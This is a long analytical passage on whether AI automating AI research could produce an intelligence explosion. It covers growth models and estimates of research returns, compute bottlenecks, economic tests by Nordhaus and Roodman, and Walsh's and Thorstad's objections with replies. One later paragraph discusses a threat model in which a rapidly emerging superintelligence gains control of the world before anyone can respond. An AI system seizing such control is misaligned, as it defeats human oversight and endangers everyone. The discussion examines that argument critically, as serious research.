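This is the growth law again, with k = 1 + a − b. Growth is faster than exponential if a is greater than b, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the factor is 0.93. With a = 0.4 and the same b, r is 0.8 and the factor is 1.07. The next table shows the results if the first doubling takes one month.

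| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = 0.4, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 0.93 months | 1.07 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.54 months | 1.87 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 months | 13.9 months |
| Doublings in the first year | about 23 | about 9 |

In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 15 months if nothing intervened. In the right-hand column, progress slows down from the start, but nine doublings still make the software about 500 times as efficient within a year. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the length of the first doubling affects the first year's progress at least as much. Eth and Davidson make the same point with an example in which r = 0.7 and the doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, still a roughly thirtyfold improvement in under a year. They consider that comparable to the current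 yearly progress of leading systems from all causes, including new hardware.

Progress can speed up even when each doubling is harder than the last, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Eth and Davidson show this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles the number of researchers that the computers can run. In one case, the first doubling needs 2 papers and each later one needs three times as many as the one before. One researcher completes the first doubling in 2 months, two researchers take 3 months to write the next 6 papers, and four take 4.5 months to write the next 18, so progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months, and the total time approaches 8 months however many doublings follow.

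### Estimates of r

Since r also describes research by humans, it can be estimated before any AI system automates the work. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collect estimates of this kind, mostly from the research group Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
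| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for computer vision is the most relevant to modern AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting authors who had published work involving both computer vision and deep learning. Epoch's range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not rule out a value below 1. Its preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

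The number of authors is a rough measure of effort, and the estimate of r is sensitive to it. If efficiency doubles every nine months and effort every twelve and a half, r is about 1.4. If the true input, allowing for better-trained researchers and better equipment, had doubled every eight months, r would be about 0.9. The estimate for algorithms in general is rougher still. Eth and Davidson divided a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they warn readers to take the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

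The estimate for computer vision also doesn't quite fit the model, because it concerns the computation needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of computers can run depends on the computation needed to run each one. For image recognition, OpenAI found that the two fell at nearly the same rate, halving every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running, which gives some reason to use one as a proxy for the other.

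Eth and Davidson reach a best guess for r of 1 to 4 from these figures. They adjust upwards because the estimates leave out improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, and because they count only efficiency and not new abilities. Accounting for each omission might double r. They then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more computers to experiment on, whereas the scenario holds the number fixed. These adjustments are as large as r itself and rest on judgement rather than measurement. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30 and 60 per cent, if hardware is fixed and nobody steps in to prevent it.

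Davidson and Houlden use the model to forecast how much AI progress would accelerate. They take r to lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assume that full automation at first makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They also assume that software can become at most 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient, and that r falls a little with every doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at that ceiling. They run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and find about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. They doubt that thirty years would fit without a completely new approach to AI.

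In the same paper, Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate after the first jump at about 60 per cent. That figure follows almost directly from the range they chose for r. They spread their probability evenly over the logarithm of r between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts about 58 per cent of it above r = 1. If they had started the range at 0.2 instead, the figure would have been about 44 per cent. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers. Their result also depends heavily on the initial speed-up, an input drawn mainly from surveys and guesses.

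### The compute bottleneck

AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to think. Before adopting a new training method, a laboratory tests it, often on many systems of different sizes. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand while the laboratory's computing capacity stayed the same, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

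Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. When σ is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher σ is, the better extra researchers can make up for missing computers. The next table uses the standard formula, with equal weight on the two inputs and computing power held at 1.

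| Researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

With σ below 1 and computing power fixed, adding labour cannot raise research output above a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, a million researchers achieve barely more than a hundred would. Once output is near the ceiling, the labour term in the growth equation stops rising, leaving dA/dt = A^(1 − b), under which progress slows whatever the initial r. An r of 1.4 estimated while computing power was growing would then be of little use for predicting what happens when that growth stops.

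Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1. This keeps the equation simple because labour then always adds something and its effect shrinks by a constant proportion. But this assumption also rules out a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI research, and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so an explosion could go ahead without more computers. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest current systems, they are strong complements, with σ close to zero, so more cognitive labour alone might not be enough for an explosion.

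The difference comes from what counts as a useful experiment. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 test runs of a given size. If software becomes twice as efficient, it can do 200 such runs on the same machines, so better software alone relieves the shortage of computers. But if a test is informative only when it is nearly as large as the best system the laboratory could build, the laboratory will use the gain to make each test larger, and the number of tests will stay at 100. Whitfill and Wu conclude that whether a software explosion is possible depends heavily on this point. They acknowledge that their data are limited, particularly their measures of research computing and wages.

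Eth and Davidson had given several reasons why small experiments might be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also catch design flaws before a run begins, stop runs once the result was clear, and focus on prompts and tools that need little training. These are plausible ways of getting more from each experiment, which would raise σ or delay the ceiling. But none of them shows that σ is above 1, and a method that works in small systems does not always work in large ones.

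Two papers from the autumn of 2026 break the problem down further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two feedback loops, one in which better algorithms directly help to find further algorithms and one in which they do so by making AI systems more capable. The loops could weaken if people still have to do some parts of the research. Laboratories might also run short of computing power for experiments, for running the AI researchers or for training new systems, or run out of data. Relieving one shortage doesn't remove the others, so the few tasks that only people can do could still hold up a laboratory with plenty of computing power for experiments.

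*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concentrates on those human tasks. It models research as a set of complementary tasks, with σ between 0 and 1. More efficient AI gets more research work out of each computer, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the extreme case of fixed proportions, if people must still do 10 per cent of the work and move all their time to it, research can become at most ten times as fast. Making the AI cheaper or faster does not change that limit, but reducing the human share to 5 per cent raises it to twenty times. This suggests that measures of efficiency, on which most estimates of r rely, could miss the kind of progress that matters most before research is fully automated. The model does not cover shortages of computing power for experiments or training, so it cannot settle the question that divides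 Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

Training time is a separate obstacle, because the largest systems take months to train and a better design brings no benefit until a system has been trained with it. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, they fit into 8 months. But gains used to shorten runs cannot also improve the systems, so progress accelerates less than one would expect from r alone. Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

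### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He uses "singularity" to mean that economic growth rises sharply and keeps accelerating after improvements in computing and AI cross some boundary. He was not testing Good's mechanism. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) presents a growth model in which this acceleration can happen and derives tests from it. A journal published the final version four years later (Nordhaus, 2021).

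The outcome again depends on an elasticity of substitution, this time between labour and information capital such as computers and software. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, a commentary on the working paper, describes a typical simulation in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, firms use more and more of the improving input, and capital takes a growing share of national income. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

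In a simplified version, the stock of capital grows at the same rate as output, capital starts with 30 per cent of income, and the economy at first grows by about 4 per cent a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share of income rises by 2 per cent of its value each year. After 30 years the share is about 55 per cent and the economy is growing by 12 per cent a year. After 50 years the share is 82 per cent and growth is 44 per cent. Growth becomes infinite after about 60 years, when capital receives all income. It accelerates because cheap machines take over more and more of production, even though nothing in this economy improves itself in Good's sense.

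The model implies that early signs should appear in statistics long before growth explodes. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, summarises Nordhaus's six tests for these signs. For example, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital's share of income should be rising towards 100 per cent. Productivity growth has been slowing instead. According to Hanson, Nordhaus's best estimates have the opposite sign from the model's prediction in four of the six tests. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which the forum post takes to mean not before 2100.

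This is good evidence that the process in Nordhaus's model was not under way when he collected his data. But the data predate the current expansion of AI, and a slow change in what the economy produces is only one route to explosive growth. If AI systems took over research inside a few companies and began doubling their own efficiency every month, productivity statistics would change little until the results had spread through ordinary businesses. Nordhaus's tests could therefore miss the start of a software intelligence explosion, though they would probably detect a gradual economic shift toward explosive growth.

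### Roodman's fit

David Roodman studied a much longer period in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and in a later version (Roodman, 2026). He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE or earlier. The growth rate rose over that period, so an exponential curve fits the data badly.

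Von Foerster had fitted a smooth curve to population and read off a date. Roodman's model also lets the growth rate depend on the level already reached, but it adds chance at every step, so plagues, wars and lucky inventions can move the economy away from its expected path. The model therefore predicts a range of outcomes for each period instead of a single value. When Roodman fitted it to the historical series, it implied that an explosion of world product was all but inevitable, with a median year of 2047.

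Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth should if the model has the right amount of randomness. Either the model includes more randomness than there was, or the data are smoother than history. The second is quite possible, since scholars have filled in the figures for early periods such as the Bronze Age from sparse evidence. The model's close fit therefore supports the general pattern of acceleration better than it supports the date it predicts.

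Roodman does not treat 2047 as a simple prediction. He concludes from the conflict between this result and ordinary expectations that standard theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

### Why the two tests disagree

Nordhaus looked at recent decades and Roodman at twelve thousand years. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, while the growth of world product has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. He argues that theories in which growth comes from new ideas can explain both patterns if they account for the demographic transition, the change after which richer societies had fewer children.

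For most of history, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventions, which produced more food. In the research-production model, this corresponds to setting L = A, so that labour grows with technology and growth can accelerate. After the demographic transition, extra output no longer produced extra people. Labour and the number of researchers grew independently of output, technology could grow only in proportion to them, and growth became roughly exponential.

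Roodman's curve extends the trend from the period when the loop was closed, while Nordhaus's data come from the period when it was open. An explosion in 2047 would require the loop to close again. AI could close it if output could buy more workers in the form of computers and software. The long record would then be a better guide to future growth than the 150 years of steady growth, which would reflect a temporary shortage of people. If AI cannot do some essential part of the work, that part will limit growth as population does today, and growth will still depend on how fast people can supply it.

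## The objections of Walsh and Thorstad, and the replies

Two critics of the singularity hypothesis concede a good deal about what machines will be able to do. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away. He doubted only that the intelligence of a machine able to redesign itself would then grow exponentially and soon exceed that of people by orders of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the growth that advocates expect to follow. AI systems that match or beat people at particular tasks therefore don't refute either critic.

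### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers Walsh's six arguments one by one, although he had raised much the same difficulties himself two years earlier. He too thinks an intelligence explosion may never happen, but he considers it more likely than Walsh does.

Walsh begins with Vinge's remark that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. He concludes that faster chips alone will not make a machine more intelligent. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has done the experiment. Animals have learned some sign language and simple arithmetic, and he thinks a dog with thousands of years of training might play a decent game. He also points out that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. However, the faster processor would still need a speech-recognition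 program, which is close to Walsh's point.

The factual disagreement about dogs matters little. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the more relevant case of an emulated human brain. An emulated researcher running a thousand times faster than a living one would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. Walsh's argument rules out an explosion that comes from speed alone, but not one that comes from speeding up machines that already do research well.

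Walsh also objects to the assumption that human intelligence is a tipping point. Intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to humans, and advocates rarely specify whether a machine must pass the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed people that they were less special than they had thought, and Walsh expects AI to do the same. Some advocates answer that humans are special in that only they can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes humans are intelligent enough to design a machine that can start the process leading to a singularity, which is what the advocates need to prove.

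Yampolskiy's defence of the human level relies on the Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a person following fixed rules, with unlimited paper and time, can compute exactly the functions that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. He infers that human intelligence is special because it is equivalent to a universal machine. But an ordinary laptop is also universal, apart from its limited memory, and laptops don't redesign themselves. An intelligence explosion depends on how well and how quickly a system designs, while the thesis covers only what the system could eventually compute.

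A better reply is that the relevant threshold is the level at which machines can do the work of AI researchers. That level is near the human level only because humans do the work now, so the reply doesn't need the claim that the human level is special in general. This settles the part of the dispute about definitions, but not the factual question of whether machines as good as today's researchers would make progress fast enough for an explosion.

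Walsh considers his argument about *meta-intelligence* one of the strongest objections. He thinks advocates confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. By 2016 deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech recognition, but learning to recognise speech had not made any system better at improving deep learning. It was people who had improved it, with difficulty. It is also much easier for a person to get better at one task than at learning in general, and IQ has risen only slowly over the past century.

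Yampolskiy replies to this objection that a superintelligence, by definition, surpasses people in every domain, including AI research. He admits that this leaves open whether intelligence can be improved much further, and he calls the objection probably the strongest of the six.

Later evidence has weakened Walsh's premise. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Ord calls these contributions to AI research minor, and each automated only part of the work. But they show that skill at other tasks can carry over to improving AI, so the objection no longer gives a reason to rule out an intelligence explosion. Walsh is still right that the ability to improve AI can't be inferred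 from skill at other tasks and has to be measured separately.

Walsh's argument from *diminishing returns* starts from the history of AI, in which researchers have often made quick progress on a problem and then got stuck. Like McDermott, he notes that endless improvements can add up to a limited total, for example if each is half as large as the last. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the further scientists get in understanding a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step.

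Yampolskiy replies with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms shrink towards zero although their sum grows without limit. He is right that shrinking gains need not have a finite total. But if machine intelligence grew this way, it would eventually pass any level too slowly to be called an explosion. The sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. If each generation of machines took a month, the gains would take over a thousand years to add up to ten times the first one.

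Both examples leave out how long each improvement takes. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the *generation time*. If it started at a month and halved with every generation, even Yampolskiy's shrinking gains would pass every level within two months. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an explosion, slow it or hardly affect it, depending on how fast the gains shrink and how fast the generations shorten. Only evidence about real AI research can settle which of these applies.

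Walsh's last two arguments concern limits. Physical laws limit every machine, and complex systems may have other limits. His example is Dunbar's number, a human limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships, inferred from a correlation between the brain size of primates and the size of their social groups. Intelligence might have a similar limit, and Walsh sees little reason to assume that it lies far above the human level. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be so remote that they never matter in practice. Neither offers an estimate. Dunbar's number is an odd example because it rises with brain size, and engineers can build larger machines. Like Chalmers's structural obstacles, such limits rule out an explosion only if they lie close to the human level.

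Some limits are mathematical. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and faster computers won't change this. Other problems are solvable, but the work grows too quickly as the problems get larger. If a program has to check every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

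Yampolskiy answers that superintelligence does not require solving such problems. This is correct, since people can't solve them either and a machine could far surpass people without doing so. His suggestion that quantum computers might escape the limits is less convincing, because they can't decide undecidable problems either. Walsh's point fails as an argument about what "superintelligent" means, but it would become serious if designing better AI turned out to resemble the search through yes-or-no choices, with each doubling of computing power bringing only a small, fixed gain. Thorstad presents evidence for such a pattern.

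### Thorstad's definition

In the final version of his paper, published in 2024, Thorstad attacks a hypothesis that makes three claims. First, the general intelligence of artificial agents grows through recursive self-improvement. Second, this growth accelerates and continues for a sustained period. Third, it ends in a discontinuity in human history, with humanity's fate in the hands of agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

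Exponential growth often isn't fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Thorstad says most advocates therefore have faster growth in mind, usually the hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's second case, which reaches infinity by a fixed date. But fast exponential growth would be enough for an explosion, and Thorstad's evidence against hyperbolic growth does not automatically count against it.

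Thorstad insists on "sustained" because many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the projections he cites have it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. A reader of Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, on a forum for effective altruists, asked why an explosion would have to last more than a few days. The reply was that brief acceleration produces something like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The definition depends on how much growth occurs, regardless of how long it takes, so a thousandfold rise in a week would satisfy it but a threefold rise over a century would not.

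### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's first reason is about the burden of proof. He considers the hypothesis implausible before looking at the evidence, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make it credible. This reason affects how much evidence advocates need, but doesn't show that an explosion is impossible or would be slow. Its strength depends on how unusual accelerating growth is.

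*Summary* (Harris 2024) described the paper on the same forum, where the AI forecaster Jaime Sevilla objected that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called this deeply misleading. He said that the fastest sustained growth ever observed was exponential, and that history contained a series of shifts from slower to faster growth. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, answered that such shifts sounded very much like acceleration.

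The long record of growth favours Greenblatt and makes the hypothesis less extraordinary, though it is not evidence about machines. Roodman's fit shows growth rates rising over thousands of years, and Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer in which the growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to population size. Thorstad allows that population may have grown hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century. But growth in the leading economies has been steady for about 150 years. A commenter under Kruus's post who appealed to Roodman's work also conceded that faster economic growth does not imply a singularity in intelligence.

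Thorstad's second reason is that *good ideas become harder to find*. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy ones go first, and the rest live deeper and are harder to fool. His examples come from three fields:

| Field | Period | Research input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | about 18 times as much effort | the same pace, a doubling about every two years |
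| New drugs | 1950s to 2000s | each billion dollars, adjusted for inflation | from more than 40 approved drugs to less than one |
| Farming in developed countries | 1971–1991 | spending up by more than 60 per cent | growth in yields per acre down by 15 per cent |

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem as human researchers, because good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking. Even a slow decline in research productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

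Sevilla replied that standard models of innovation assume strong diminishing returns and still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and output can buy more AI workers. Thorstad accepted that diminishing returns are not decisive, since an advocate can always assume faster growth to offset them. In the research-production model, progress accelerates despite them if the returns to research, r, exceed 1.

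Thorstad's main example is well above that threshold. Over those 43 years, the capacity of chips doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second, as Eth and Davidson did for software, gives an r of about 5. A field can therefore be a clear example of ideas getting harder to find and still have returns high enough for an explosion, provided that its products do the research and that doubling their capacity doubles the amount of research. The objection shows that growth will be slower than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but it can't show that growth will fail to accelerate.

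The third reason is *bottlenecks*. An algorithm runs no faster than its slowest part allows. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, as with research tasks that only people can do, the overall gain is at most tenfold. Thorstad expects bottlenecks in software that is already near its best possible performance, and in hardware, which requires mines, factories and power stations. He sometimes writes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but his arithmetic supports a weaker claim, because a tenfold gain would still fit ten years of progress into one.

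One of Harris's readers answered that computing power, data and algorithms can partly replace one another. A laboratory short of data can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to produce more. Another reader thought the objection would also have ruled out superhuman AI at chess and Go, which bottlenecks did not prevent. But a program can play millions of games against itself, whereas a new drug has to be tested on patients.

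Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled this difference. In the simulation, an agent chooses hypotheses and tests them. A more intelligent agent picks the most promising hypothesis more often, but its tests take just as long as any other agent's. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to make all the available discoveries in a digital setting. In a physical setting, where each test took a hundred times as long, it needed 902.

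Much of the model's result follows from the assumption that a more intelligent agent can't invent quicker tests or learn several things from one test. The model still shows why the bottleneck objection is stronger for some activities than others. Luuk says the constraint is weaker for purely digital work, which includes a good deal of AI research. Whitfill and Wu's opposite results, however, leave open how far a shortage of computing power would slow that research. Bottlenecks will probably slow any explosion, and they could prevent one if a process that can't be sped up is essential to every route.

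Thorstad's fourth reason, *physical constraints*, also draws on Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. Packing more transistors into a given area makes a chip harder to power and cool. A new factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Many forecasters expect the trend to end this decade, and Thorstad writes that most of the others think it has already ended.

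These are good reasons to expect this one trend to stop. They apply less to software, because a program can become more efficient on the same chips. Even for hardware, people can make more chips after transistors stop shrinking. As with Walsh's limits, the constraint's importance depends on how early it takes effect, which neither Thorstad nor most of his opponents estimate.

### Hardware, performance and labour

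The fifth reason is that *intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it*. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain in what sense it is true. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

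A commenter on a later defence of the hypothesis noted a similar pattern in language models, where OpenAI's results showed accuracy rising linearly as computing power rose exponentially. The pattern has therefore held since Thompson's survey, but its implications are less clear. Steady gains on the Elo scale for chess, for instance, are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Accuracy has a different defect, because it can't exceed 100 per cent and so could never grow exponentially for long.

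Thorstad invited advocates to supply a measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and wrote that no plausible one was available. Evaluators have since found a candidate, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It is debatable whether task length measures intelligence in the sense he requires, but his statement that nobody has offered such a measure is out of date.

A commenter under Kruus's post says the best arguments for something like the hypothesis rely on the supply of research labour and don't need a measure of intelligence. If investment keeps driving down the price of a year of a researcher's work, AI could provide orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do, even if no single system were orders of magnitude smarter than a person. A computer with a million times the capacity can run roughly a million copies of a program that does research, though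 it may not run one that is a million times better at chess.

This answer depends on how much the copies can contribute. *Rebooting the singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, assumes that doubling computing power doubles research effort. A reader of Kirk-Giannini's post about the paper (2025) objected that each human researcher brings different training and ideas, while each AI would be an identical clone. Kirk-Giannini asked him to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer. He argued that her copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a firm that kept hiring would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies would add output in proportion, but he thought a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots.

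The dispute matters because it can determine whether the condition for an explosion is met. If doubling the number of copies increased useful labour only one and a half times, an r of 1.2 would in effect fall to about 0.7, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

Ord adds that a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but he notes that an intelligence explosion proper still lacks a model. The labour argument therefore answers Thorstad's doubt about the consequences of AI research better than his doubt about intelligence. Thorstad's fifth reason rules out a simple inference from faster chips to smarter machines, but not a very large increase in the amount of research.

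### Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Someone who accepts all five reasons could still believe the hypothesis if there were good positive evidence for it, so Thorstad examines the two most developed philosophical cases in its favor. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He wrote that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but that Turing could design a computer while the average human could design nothing of importance. Thorstad calls this the *observational argument* and raises two objections.

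Chalmers uses Turing as an example to argue that small differences in ability can have large effects, and there are two objections to this. The first is that the example comes from a single, favourable point in history, when easy discoveries in computing were still available. Critics can agree that small differences in ability had large effects then and still doubt that they would after many rounds of self-improvement. The second is that the argument switches between intelligence and the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Talking about design ability throughout would not help Chalmers, because the machines Turing designed may have had no ability to design anything, and Turing's own design ability may have been far above average rather than slightly above it.

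Both objections succeed. A single example cannot establish a general law, and Turing's is not a clear instance of that law. The objections leave the thesis unsupported but do not show that it is false.

Bostrom's case is more detailed, and Thorstad sorts its reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some are plausible events that would bring only limited gains, such as simplifying the first brain emulation or training a system on the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad notes that humanity already has that library and that its benefits have been limited. Other reasons restate the hope behind the hypothesis, as when Bostrom suggests that a single software insight might suddenly produce superintelligence. Thorstad doesn't deny that this is possible, but he finds no evidence that it is likely.

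Third, Bostrom claimed that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, and inferred from this that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad objects that the doubling describes hardware, that intelligence has grown much more slowly, and that effort rose eighteenfold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's equation would then not give even exponential growth.

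The correction about effort does less damage than Thorstad suggests. The effort needed for each doubling of hardware capacity did rise eighteenfold, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for each added *unit*. At one doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling at the end added about three million times as much as one at the start. Effort per unit therefore fell by a factor of more than 150,000. This is a little slower than Bostrom assumed, and it corresponds to a recalcitrance of about 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. If the system then supplies all the design effort, in proportion to its capacity, the equation becomes:

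dI/dt = I / (1/I^0.8) = I^1.8

The exponent is still well above 1, so growth is still hyperbolic. Thorstad's conclusion follows only if his other correction is also made. If intelligence rose by equal steps while the effort behind each step grew eighteenfold, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold too, and the feedback would fade. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the quantity in the equation is intelligence per system or the amount of work that a stock of machines can do. Bostrom did not show that his historical record concerned intelligence per system, and Thorstad is right that the record can't support the claim Bostrom based on it.

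### Weaker forms of the hypothesis

Many of Thorstad's critics defend a weaker claim than the one he attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson define the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress that follows once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is easier to support than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. They also offer evidence that progress in machine learning could meet the strong version's demanding assumptions about growth. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another of Harris's commenters, proposed a test based on economic growth rather than intelligence. The economy would have to grow more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26 per cent a year.

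Thorstad replied to the economic arguments that his paper was about the technological singularity, and that economists could discuss an economic singularity among themselves. Matthew Barnett, another participant, saw no real distinction between the two, because economists generally consider innovation the main cause of long-term growth. Harris disagreed. He thought AI that did most useful work might transform the economy without being able to overpower humanity, so evidence of economic transformation would not establish that AI could overpower us. Harris's distinction is more useful here, because each side can be right about its own claim.

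A well-known argument for catastrophic risk from Bostrom and Yudkowsky holds that a superintelligence would emerge so quickly that a single system could gain control of the world before anyone could respond. Thorstad points out that without an intelligence explosion, this argument no longer explains why the system would emerge so quickly or be so powerful. He recognises that other writers argue for catastrophic risk without an explosion, but says they must also explain how systems that emerged more slowly could gain dominance while rivals and governments were reacting, how systems with less extreme abilities could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors.

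Several of the dangers that Ord lists require much less than an intelligence explosion. If AI multiplied the speed of AI research by some fixed amount, capabilities might advance faster than safety research and public deliberation. Each new model might be a larger jump from the last, giving society less chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months would also give a larger advantage in capability over rivals. These effects don't depend on a growth curve that reaches infinity, so Thorstad's objections to hyperbolic growth don't rule them out. They are reasons to expect less time and less control, but they don't by themselves show that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

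*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position. It accepts that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable, but argues it is credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do in ways that matter for safety. This position fits the objections better than outright rejection does. Bottlenecks and the time each generation takes are strong objections to Bostrom's takeoff in minutes or hours, but much weaker objections to several years of progress in one year, which would be possible even under a tenfold cap.

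## AI systems doing AI research: what has been measured

AI laboratories now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The figures concern three different things: the *share of the work* that AI does, the resulting *speed-up* in progress, and *compounding*, in which each speed-up produces a larger one. Only compounding would be an explosion of the kind Good described, but people often cite the figures as signs that the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion has started.

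AI can do a large share of a researcher's coding but give only a small speed-up to her work overall. Suppose she spends 30 per cent of her week writing code and AI takes over 80 per cent of that. She saves 24 per cent of her time, so she works about 1.3 times as fast, or less if she has to check the AI's code.

A speed-up can also occur without compounding. The table shows three ways research might continue after doubling in speed. Each entry is the total progress made, measured in years at the old pace.

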